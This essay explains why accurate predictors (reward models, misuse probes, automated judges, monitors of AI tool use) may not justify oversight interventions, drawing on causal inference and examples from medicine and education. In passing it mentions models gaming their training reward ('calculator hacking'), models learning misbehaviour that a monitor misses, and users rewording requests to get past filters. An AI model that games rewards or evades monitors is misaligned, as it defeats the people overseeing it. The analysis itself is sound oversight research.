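# When predictive accuracy fails to justify intervention decisions in AI oversight

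## The predictors used to oversee AI, and what accuracy measures

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it does and intervening when it does something harmful or unwanted. People do some of this by reading outputs and investigating complaints, but a widely used chatbot produces far more text than any staff could read. Developers therefore leave much of the initial review to predictors, which are learned models that take in a case, such as an answer or a user's conversation, and output a score or a forecast. The score may lead to an intervention, such as a penalty during training, a blocked reply, a banned account, a call to the police, or a halted release. The overseer's decision rule specifies which scores lead to which interventions, for example "block everything above 0.8".

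Developers usually defend a predictor by citing its accuracy. They test it on held-out data, meaning cases not used in its training, and report how well its scores agree with the known answers. A predictor that fails this test is of little use, but passing it may not be enough to justify an intervention, because the intervention changes what happens next and the test data come from before that change.

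### From scores to decisions

A reward model scores answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or another AI model mark the better one, and fit a model whose scores reproduce those choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

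P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the higher-scoring answer has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison. The scores then guide which outputs to reinforce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained (called the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

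A risk classifier estimates how likely a user, a request or an output is to be harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such classifiers for Google's language model. They are "probes", small models that take as input the internal activations the language model already computes while processing a prompt. When the score for a suspected cyberattack request exceeds a threshold, Google can run a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue. Other decisions concern whole accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June of that year. That total covers several kinds of violation, and Anthropic does not say how many bans began with a classifier's score, but the company uses automated detection to help enforce its rules.

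An automated evaluator, or judge, is a model that grades another model's outputs in place of people. Developers can use its grades to help decide which model version to release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had the candidate model write a new one. A language model then graded the new replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as a forecast of the rate after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a new model and forecasts a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI released the model after judging that the rise did not materially change its risk profile.

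Monitors predict misbehaviour by the AI system itself, in training or in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, including the model's written reasoning, and the monitoring system pages people who can stop a job. An alert is a prediction that something is wrong, and stopping the job is an intervention.

### Measuring accuracy

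Reward model accuracy is usually measured as the share of pairs ranked correctly. A reward model that puts the preferred answer first in 84 pairs out of 100 has an accuracy of 84%, while random guessing would give about 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by offering four answers, only one of them right, so that guessing yields 25%. The best model in their comparison averaged 84.1 over six domains, but it scored 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones and only 66.3 on checking whether an answer obeys a precise instruction. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of pairs. During training, the reward model scores only answers written by the current policy, so its accuracy on a benchmark built from other models' answers may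 be a poor guide to how well it ranks the policy's answers.

Risk classifiers call for other measures, such as the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). If each harmful request is paired with each benign one, AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful request has the higher score. Suppose a classifier gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign requests scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank cases. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank them, and 1 means perfect ranking.

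An overseer has to pick a threshold to act on the classifier's scores, and the AUC is 0.92 whichever threshold they pick. At 0.5, the classifier flags two of the three harmful requests, a recall of 67%, and one of the four benign ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive without changing recall. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three harmful requests but flags the benign one again.

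Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe to detect users who use a language model for hacking. On one outside test set, its AUC was 0.962. At a strict threshold, its recall was 67.6% and it flagged 2.0% of benign requests. At a looser threshold, its recall was 78.7% and it flagged 5.7%. The choice between these thresholds depends on how many missed attacks an overseer would accept to avoid flagging one legitimate user, which the AUC does not measure. Kramár and colleagues include such a judgement in their procedure by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

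False positive rates also change from one setting to another. On the main test set, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages while flagging 5.44% of benign sessions. With the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions. This roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from who is using the model and for what. A change in setting can also make a probe perform worse. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which led them to design new kinds of probe.

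The frequency of misuse matters just as much. If one in a thousand sessions is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 harmful sessions and 9,990 benign ones in a million, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. That may be accurate enough for sending flagged sessions to a human reviewer, but banning every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people.

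Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 requests scored 0.2 will turn out to be harmful. Halving every score in the toy case would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but scores that had been calibrated would now understate every risk by half. The forecasts of Williams and colleagues show that a method can predict the direction of a change well and still be poorly calibrated. Where the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next, their method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for an older test built from difficult prompts. But for calculator hacking, their name for one way of gaming the training reward, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then measured 35.2. An overseer can use such forecasts to judge whether a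 new model is worse than the old one but, at least for rare behaviours, cannot rely on them to judge whether the rate will stay below a fixed maximum.

### Potential outcomes and the effect of acting

Every measure described so far compares a score with what happened. To decide whether to act, the overseer needs to compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes, an idea that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to work on randomised experiments in the 1920s. For a user whom a classifier has flagged, Y is 1 if the user later carries out an attack and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome if the company bans the account, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect of the ban on this user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the ban prevents an attack, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it provokes one.

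Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same user. If the company bans the user and no attack follows, then Y(1) = 0, but Y(0) stays unknown because the ban may have stopped an attacker or shut out a harmless student. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the whole field, from this angle, as a missing data problem. Appeals supply a little of the missing data, because the company can observe what reinstated users do with their accounts. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. But the reinstated users all chose to appeal and persuaded a reviewer, so they are a poor sample of the 11.4 million.

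Since individual effects can't be measured, researchers estimate averages over cases with the same observed features X. P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome among those cases under the decision rule in force when the data were collected. P(Y | do(action), X) is the probability of the outcome if the overseer were to set the action for all such cases. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that "do" means setting a variable to a value rather than observing it at that value. A standard predictor learns P(Y | X), which averages the results of past actions, weighted by how often past overseers took each action in such cases.

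An invented example shows how much the blend can hide. A company sorts accounts into two groups by their features, then restricts accounts at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts restricted | 90% | 10% |
| Harm rate if restricted | 2% | 5.8% |
| Harm rate if left alone | 40% | 5.8% |
| Harm rate in the records, P(Y \| X) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Effect of restricting | −38 points | 0 |

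A perfectly calibrated classifier gives both groups a score of 0.058. The restrictions prevent a great deal of harm in group A but have no effect in group B. If an overseer treated 5.8% as a low risk and lifted the restrictions, the rate of harm in group A would rise to 40%, even though the classifier had made no error.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known medical case of the same kind, in which researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The model assigned a low risk of death to patients with asthma. This was accurate for the patients in the records, because hospitals had given those with asthma intensive care and it had worked. Sending asthma patients home because of their low scores would have removed the care that made those scores low.

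Real companies seldom restrict accounts at random, as the invented company did. Confounding arises when the action and the outcome share a cause, which makes their association in the data differ from the action's effect. In a New Zealand model that van Geloven and colleagues examine, one woman's predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The drug is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk. Similarly, if investigators ban the users they find most alarming, bans will look dangerous in the data.

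Identification means showing how to compute an effect from the available data, given stated assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual assumptions: among cases with the same X, the past action was as good as random; every kind of case had some chance of each action; and one person's outcome does not depend on what the overseer did to others. A randomised trial satisfies the first by design. A strict threshold violates the second, because a company that has blocked every case scored above 0.8 has no record of what a case scored 0.9 would have done if left unblocked.

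Held-out accuracy is evidence that a score predicts under the conditions that produced the data. Sometimes an overseer needs little more than that before acting on the score. A forecast of rain, for example, is reason enough to carry an umbrella, but a rain dance is only worth holding if it causes rain, which the forecast doesn't show.

In other cases, accurate predictions can still lead to bad decisions for several reasons. The score may forecast the wrong quantity, such as the risk under current practice when the decision depends on the effect of changing that practice. Interventions hide what would have happened without them, so the cases that would expose a bad rule never enter the data. Past decisions may also have confounded the records. During training, a policy that learns to raise its reward score drifts toward answers unlike those used to check the reward model. Malik and colleagues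 conclude that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good training results but does not guarantee them. Users reword requests until they pass, and a model trained against a monitor may learn misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The scores also affect the data developers use to build the next predictor, a process researchers call performative prediction.

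## When a forecast is enough to act on, and when an effect is needed

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) used the examples of the umbrella and the rain dance to argue that economists had neglected a class of decisions. Economists who advise governments mostly try to measure what a law or programme causes, but a good forecast is enough for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella.

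### The decomposition

Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, meaning how good the result is for the person deciding. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this person knows the payoff for every combination of decision and outcome. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The "(Y)" after ∂π/∂X₀ means that the term's size depends on Y, not that it is multiplied by Y. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the prediction term. It is the direct change in payoff when the decision changes and the outcome stays the same. For an umbrella, it is large and positive in the rain and slightly negative in the dry, since umbrellas are a nuisance to carry. The walker knows both values but not which will apply, and so has to predict Y.

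The rest of the formula is the causation term. Here ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the decision changes the outcome, and ∂π/∂Y is how much a change in the outcome is worth. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0 and only the prediction term is left. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the rain dance as the opposite case, with ∂π/∂X₀ = 0, because dancing brings no benefit except through rain. A real dance would take effort, but if that effort were the same in all weather, estimating it would not require a forecast.

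Most oversight decisions are a choice between acting and not acting, and for these the split works without calculus. Write 1 for acting and 0 for not acting, with Y(1) and Y(0) as the potential outcomes. The gain from acting is

π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)) = [π(1, Y(0)) − π(0, Y(0))] + [π(1, Y(1)) − π(1, Y(0))].

The left-hand bracket is the value of acting if it did not change the outcome, and a forecast of Y(0) is enough to estimate it. The right-hand bracket is the value of the change in the outcome, which depends on the effect.

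The paper's main example is hip and knee replacement, which costs about $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, so it only makes sense for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues took the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. They trained a model on two thirds of the records to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused some of them, which would have brought the causation term back in. Overall, 4.2% of patients died during the study period, compared with 24.2% of the riskiest tenth of the test group. In a simulation of all Medicare, giving that tenth of the operations to eligible lower-risk patients instead averted 10,512 futile operations.

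Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) dispute even this example in *Against Predictive Optimization*. The same reallocation would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation averted. It also treats patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly checked this by looking at visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, which are all signs that a patient could benefit. None of them varied significantly with predicted risk. But the objection shows that a forecast of survival settles who should have surgery only if the payoff for those who survive is already known.

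### Which oversight decisions are like umbrellas

An overseer can sort decisions by asking whether acting changes the outcome that the predictor forecasts.

| Decision | Outcome forecast | Does acting change it? | What the overseer has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard an answer already written | Whether the text is harmful | No | A forecast |
| Send a conversation to a human reviewer | Whether it contains misuse | No | A forecast |
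| Delay a release | How often the model would misbehave in use | Not unless developers retrain it meanwhile | Mostly a forecast |
| Warn a user | Whether the user goes on to do harm | That is the purpose | An effect |
| Ban an account | Whether the user goes on to do harm | Perhaps, but the user can go elsewhere | An effect |
| Penalise an answer in training | What the model writes later | That is the purpose | An effect |

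Discarding an answer is the clearest case in which a forecast is enough to act on. The answer is harmful or harmless before the classifier scores it, and discarding it does not change which, so the overseer needs only the calibrated probability p that it is harmful and the relative severity of the two possible errors. Suppose that letting a harmful answer through is 20 times as bad as discarding a good one. Discarding is then worthwhile when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%.

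For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether past records are enough to score an untried rule. An overseer can apply a new threshold to last month's answers and count the errors, because each answer was just as harmful whether or not the old threshold blocked it. This doesn't work for warnings, because each user's record shows the outcome with a warning or without one, but not both.

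Whether a forecast is enough depends on how broadly the overseer defines the outcome. If the outcome is "this text contains instructions for making a weapon", an accurate forecast is enough to justify blocking the text. If it is "this person learns how to make a weapon", the overseer also needs to know the effect of blocking, because someone who meets a refusal may give up, reword the request or search the web. The same block can therefore be easier to justify as a way to keep bad text out of a product than as a way to prevent attacks.

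A forecast can also be enough when the action changes the outcome, provided that it works in every case. If acting always prevents the harm, then Y(1) = 0 for every case and the harm averted is Y(0), so acting averts the most harm in the riskiest cases. Liu and colleagues discuss American courts that use one set of risk scores for two purposes. Some defendants are jailed before trial, which can directly prevent new offences but severely restricts their liberty. Others get supervised release, such as electronic monitoring or counselling, and the evidence that it works is mixed. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to how much crime supervision would prevent, even if they are a fair guide to how much detention would prevent.

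### Targeting by risk and targeting by effect

Suppose a company can send at most 1,000 personal warnings to users whose conversations it found worrying. These users fall into two groups of more than 1,000 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm without a warning | 10% | 4% |
| Risk of harm with a warning | 9% | 1% |
| Harms averted by 1,000 warnings | 10 | 30 |

Group A might consist mostly of people who know they are breaking the rules, and group B of people who have not realised it. If the company targets by risk, it sends every warning to group A, and the expected number of harms among those 1,000 users falls from 100 to 90. Targeting by effect would send the warnings to group B instead, where the number falls from 40 to 10. Splitting the warnings evenly would avert 20 harms, so the company would do better to choose users at random than to follow its risk scores.

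The risk model has made no mistake here. It gives 0.10 to everyone in group A and 0.04 to everyone in group B, and these are exactly the rates at which unwarned users do harm. Since it is already perfectly calibrated, better calibration cannot help. The company has ranked its users by the wrong quantity. Targeting by risk means acting when

P(Y(0) = 1 | X) > t,

for some threshold t, while targeting by effect means acting when

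P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X) > t.

When the number of interventions is limited and every harm counts the same, targeting by effect averts the most harm. Targeting by risk picks the same people if the effect rises with the risk. A warning that halved everyone's risk would take 5 points off group A's risk and 2 off group B's, so the company would be right to start with group A. In the example, a warning instead removes a tenth of group A's risk and three quarters of group B's. An overseer who targets by risk in order to avert harm is therefore assuming that the effect rises with the risk, even if they have never tried to estimate the effect.

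The forecast still limits the effect, because a warning can't avert more harm than would have happened without it. In a third group with a risk of 0.5%, 1,000 perfect warnings would avert only five harms. A good risk model is therefore useful for deciding whom not to warn, even where it doesn't help much in choosing among the rest.

Forecasts are less useful still when the overseer has several actions to choose from. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simple model of a college. A student returns for a second year only if they are not overworked at a job and have grasped the necessary mathematics. Financial aid fixes the overwork, and tutoring fixes the trouble with mathematics.

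Suppose there are 1,000 students and each problem affects 20% of them independently. Then 160 are only overworked, 160 only lack the mathematics, and 40 have both problems. A perfect forecast identifies all 360 who will drop out, but not why. If the college tutors all 360, it rescues the 160 who lack only the mathematics. Suppose the college instead uses a test and a short survey to find the students who lack the mathematics and are not overworked. This is a poor forecast of who will drop out, because it identifies only 160 of the 360, but tutoring those 160 rescues all of them for less than half the cost. The paper proves that, within its model, predicting the outcome is never the best basis for choosing actions unless a single decisive action exists.

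### Evidence from colleges and schools

Experiments are needed to find out whether risk and effect go together in practice, and some of the best come from education. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two trials with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. American students must renew their application for federal aid every year, and many miss the deadline that gives them priority. In the trials, students chosen at random received text and email reminders. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

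The researchers then asked which students a college should remind if it could reach only half of them. They used a standard predictor to estimate each student's chance of applying without a reminder, and a "causal forest" to estimate how much a reminder would change that chance. A causal forest repeatedly divides students by characteristics such as age and grades, looking for subgroups that differ as much as possible in the gap between the application rates of reminded and unreminded students.

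Because the trial assigned reminders at random, its data could also be used to test rules for choosing students that nobody had used. In 2017 every student had an even chance of getting a reminder. So for any rule, about half of the students it would remind, and about half of those it would leave out, were in fact treated as the rule prescribed. Their results give a fair estimate of what the rule would have achieved. Athey and colleagues built each rule on one part of the data and tested it on another, because a rule can look better than it is when tested on the data used to build it.

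| Whom to remind first (half of the students, 2017) | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effect, by causal forest | About 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Those with the largest effect, by a simple model built on the forecast | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Targeting the students who seemed most in need was worse than choosing at random, as in the example of the warnings. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is a weak push that works on students already close to applying but does little for the rest. Targeting the students most likely to apply would have worked fairly well. Both approaches had seemed plausible beforehand, and it took the experiment to determine which was better.

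The simple model deserves a closer look because it makes good use of an ordinary predictor. It assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of applying, where the log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)]:

log-odds of applying = α(x) + βt,

with t equal to 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the others. The forecast supplies α(x), a student's log-odds without a reminder, and the experiment supplies β. A fixed shift in log-odds moves middling probabilities the most. A shift that takes 50% up to 57% takes 5% only to about 6.5%. The model therefore puts students with middling chances first.

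An overseer should be careful about copying this. Athey and colleagues warn that the model may do badly if effects do not follow the assumed curve, and in the warnings example they do not. Serious misuse is also rare, and when all the risks are far below 50%, a fixed shift in log-odds changes the highest risk most. The model would therefore send every warning to group A, just as the risk scores did.

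Other studies have found different patterns. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza in which targeting customers by their predicted chance of cancelling a service did considerably worse than targeting them by estimated effect. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that predicts how long people will claim unemployment benefits and requires those with the longest predictions to attend employment services and training. A 2003 study by Black and others found that the predictions were generally unrelated to how much the programme helped. For supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues found that the estimated effect on missed court dates was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, though its size differed a good deal by race. An overseer could not tell from these results how predicted risk and effect would be related for a new intervention.

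*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to predict whether they will finish high school on time. The predictions are good. Nearly 97% of the pupils it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk.

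The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the label helped pupils. The system labels pupils high-risk when their score crosses a threshold. Pupils just on either side of the threshold are almost alike, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably caused by the label. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%.

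That interval includes both no effect and an effect that any school would welcome. The study estimates the effect only for pupils near the threshold, and it measures the combined effect of the label and whatever schools did in response. Schools may have done little, since the state recommends but does not require that they attend to high-risk pupils first. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether help works, but better evidence that a state can run an accurate predictor for nearly a decade without being able to show that it has done any good.

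Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the individual scores were necessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. A model that used only facts about schools and districts was slightly less accurate than the full one, but it picked out a group at least as suitable for help. This argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Accuracy figures can't confirm this, because it is a claim about the effect of help.

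A trial of 964 students at Georgia State University had a better result. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluators' report, 68% of the students in a new advising programme graduated within six years, against 61% of the control group. The programme included alerts from a predictor, regular reviews of degree plans, and a dedicated adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. The trial measured the effect of the whole programme, and no group received the advisers without the alerts.

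Georgia State was also one of eleven universities in the trial. Among the 10,037 students across all eleven, 70% of each group graduated. Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, a review by one of the trial's funders, judges the study to be well conducted, so poor research is unlikely to explain the difference between the overall result and Georgia State's. Chance might account for some of it. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the probability that at least one of the eleven universities would show a result as statistically strong as Georgia State's, in either direction, would still be about 18%. But Georgia State had developed the approach and was the only university to continue the programme after the third year, so there are reasons to expect a larger effect there than at the others.

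At Georgia State, the gain went mostly to students at higher risk. Among Black students, the graduation rate was 55% in the control group and 70% in the programme. Among other students, it was 68% and 69%. Here, unlike in New York, targeting students by risk would have come close to targeting them by effect. The evaluators note that Black students had more meetings with their advisers and more help from them, which may explain part of the difference.

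Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used the advisers' logs to study what people had added to the alerts. The logs covered 5,269 meetings and 20 kinds of advice, such as changing a timetable or seeing a career counsellor. Among students who looked the same in the administrative data available to an algorithm, the researchers tested whether those who received a given kind of advice had different results from those who did not. They found a difference for five kinds, which made up about two thirds of all the advice given. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and family circumstances, which administrative data would mostly miss.

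The test cannot prove that the advisers chose well. Advice that helped everyone equally would pass it even if advisers had given it at random, and Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone can't determine whether they chose well. Still, if much of the benefit came from the advisers' knowledge, a university that bought the alerts and cut back on advisers should not expect the same 7-point improvement.

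### When a forecast has to stand in for an effect

Many organisations target interventions by predicted risk because the effects of intervening are hard to estimate. They can train a risk model on records they already have. To estimate an effect, they need either an experiment or strong assumptions about why past cases received different treatment, and they may have to wait years for the outcomes.

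Estimating an effect also takes far more cases than forecasting a risk. Suppose the company with the warnings runs a trial in group A, with 1,000 users who get a warning and 1,000 who don't. It will estimate the 10% risk without a warning with a standard error of just under 1 point. The standard error of the effect will be 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect. To reduce that error to a third of the effect, the company would need about 15,500 users in each arm. No company will ever have enough cases to estimate effects on the rarest and worst kinds of misuse.

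An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right choice. If the trials put the effect of a warning at 3 points in group A and 5 in group B, both numbers would be off by 2 points, but the company would still send its warnings to group B. Athey and colleagues' causal forest had this kind of harmless bias. They tested how closely actual differences in effect followed the estimated ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and got values between 0.55 and 0.79. The forest's estimates overstated the differences between students, but ranked the students well enough to comfortably beat a random choice.

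Noise damages a ranking more than this sort of bias does, and a risk model usually has less noise than estimates of effects. Athey and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Fernández-Loría and Provost, who found that targeting by a forecast can be better when effect estimates are noisy. But someone still has to know whether effects rise or fall with risk, and a ranking is enough only when the number of interventions is fixed. To decide whether to send any warnings at all, the company has to know how much harm a warning averts and whether that outweighs its drawbacks.

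Organisations may also have moral reasons to target by risk. Liu and colleagues accept that a housing agency, for instance, may want to put the most vulnerable people first even if its help would achieve more for others. They ask only that organisations openly defend such a choice on moral grounds rather than present it as efficient.

Wang and colleagues are much less accommodating. They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 likely examples in news reports, research papers and other sources, and studied eight closely, including tools for setting bail, screening families for child abuse and hiring. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the developers show otherwise. One of their seven objections is that good predictions may not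 lead to good decisions. People with the same score respond differently to the same treatment, and the treatment can even cause what the score predicted, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Prediction also narrows the range of actions that officials consider. A score for the risk of missing a court date may lead a judge to detain people, although a simple reminder of the date reduces missed appearances.

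Wang and colleagues write that they found no problem where the best intervention could be identified without causal modelling. However, they were looking at consequential decisions about people, where a forecast alone is probably seldom enough to choose an action. Their definition excludes a filter that discards harmful answers, since the filter judges text that already exists. It does cover banning a user or reporting one to the police because of what they might do, and the demand that developers justify themselves seems reasonable in those cases.

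For organisations that intend to use predictors anyway, Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models to predict what would happen with and without the intervention. This requires the same causal assumptions as estimating an effect, but unlike a single forecast, the predictions don't become wrong just because the organisation starts to intervene more or less often. Liu and colleagues also suggest treating the introduction of a predictor as an intervention itself, and comparing it with what staff would do without it. The company with the warnings might compare its predictor with a simple rule, such as warning everyone who asks about certain chemicals, and measure the difference in harms averted per 1,000 warnings.

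## Why accuracy after deployment can hide harm

Comparing outcomes with and without a predictor takes an experiment. It is easier to keep measuring the predictor's accuracy after deployment and retrain it if the accuracy drops. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) write in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that American and European guidance on medical AI mostly recommends this kind of monitoring. They prove that a predictor can pass this check even though it makes patients worse off, and that one that helps patients can fail it.

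An accuracy check after deployment does not measure how much introducing the system changes the average outcome, because it only covers cases where the organisation deployed the system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls this change the deployment effect.

### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

The proof uses a simple setting in which each patient has one binary feature X, such as a fast-growing or slow-growing tumour. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. After deployment, they treat only the patients for whom the model f(X) forecasts a probability of outcome Y above a threshold λ. The threshold lies between the two groups' forecasts, so the new rule changes the treatment of exactly one group. The mix of patients stays the same.

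van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model and its threshold "self-fulfilling" if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because it concerns only how well the model ranks patients. They call the model "harmful" to a group if that group's average outcome is worse under the new rule than under the old one. Nothing changes for the other group, so a model that harms one group also makes the overall average worse.

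Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, the hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them lower scores and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped while still giving it to patients it did not help.

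A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients illustrates what happens to the AUC. Half have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Slow tumours: survivors among 500 | Fast tumours: survivors among 500 | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 300 | 200 | 50% | 0.60 |
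| Treat only slow tumours | 300 | 100 | 40% | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower score. Under the old rule, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow tumours and 300 of the 500 non-survivors had fast ones, so both shares and the AUC are 0.60. Under the new rule, the shares are 300 of 400 survivors (0.75) and 400 of 600 non-survivors (0.67), so the AUC is 0.71.

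Using the model has caused 100 extra deaths within six months, and its AUC has risen by 0.11. All the extra deaths are among patients it had ranked lower, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. An analyst who saw only the two AUC figures would report that the model works better in practice than it did in testing.

Whenever doctors used to treat everyone and the new rule withdraws a helpful treatment from the patients with the worse outlook, those patients' outcomes get worse and the AUC must rise. The proof holds however accurate the model was on the old data, so more careful testing before deployment offers no protection. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose after deployment, in some cases by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

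Doctors do sometimes ration treatment in this way. The paper cites the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. This example does not show that the score harms anyone. The score would harm those patients if the treatment helps them more than doctors think, and we could not determine whether it does from the score's accuracy.

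*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) describes a similar risk in job training. In Swiss records, unemployed people with a high predicted risk of staying out of work had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most. An employment office that denied them places because it considered them unlikely to find work would help make its own forecasts come true. Zezulka and Genin consider such forecasts more insidious than the low risk scores given to pneumonia patients with asthma. If doctors sent those patients home, unexpected deaths would at least alert someone to the mistake, but nobody is surprised when people do badly after a model predicted they would.

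### What a rise or fall in AUC means

In this simple setting, three facts are enough for an analyst to tell whether a model did harm: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, which patients doctors treated before deployment, and whether the AUC rose or fell afterward.

| Outcome forecast | Treated under the new rule | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Those with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
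| Good, such as survival | Those with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Those at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved apart. Since only one group's treatment changed, the analyst can tell which group's outcomes changed and in which direction. The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. In the bottom row, the high-risk group has started receiving an intervention, so a rising AUC means its risk has gone up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender who charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, and the extra cost pushes some of them into default.

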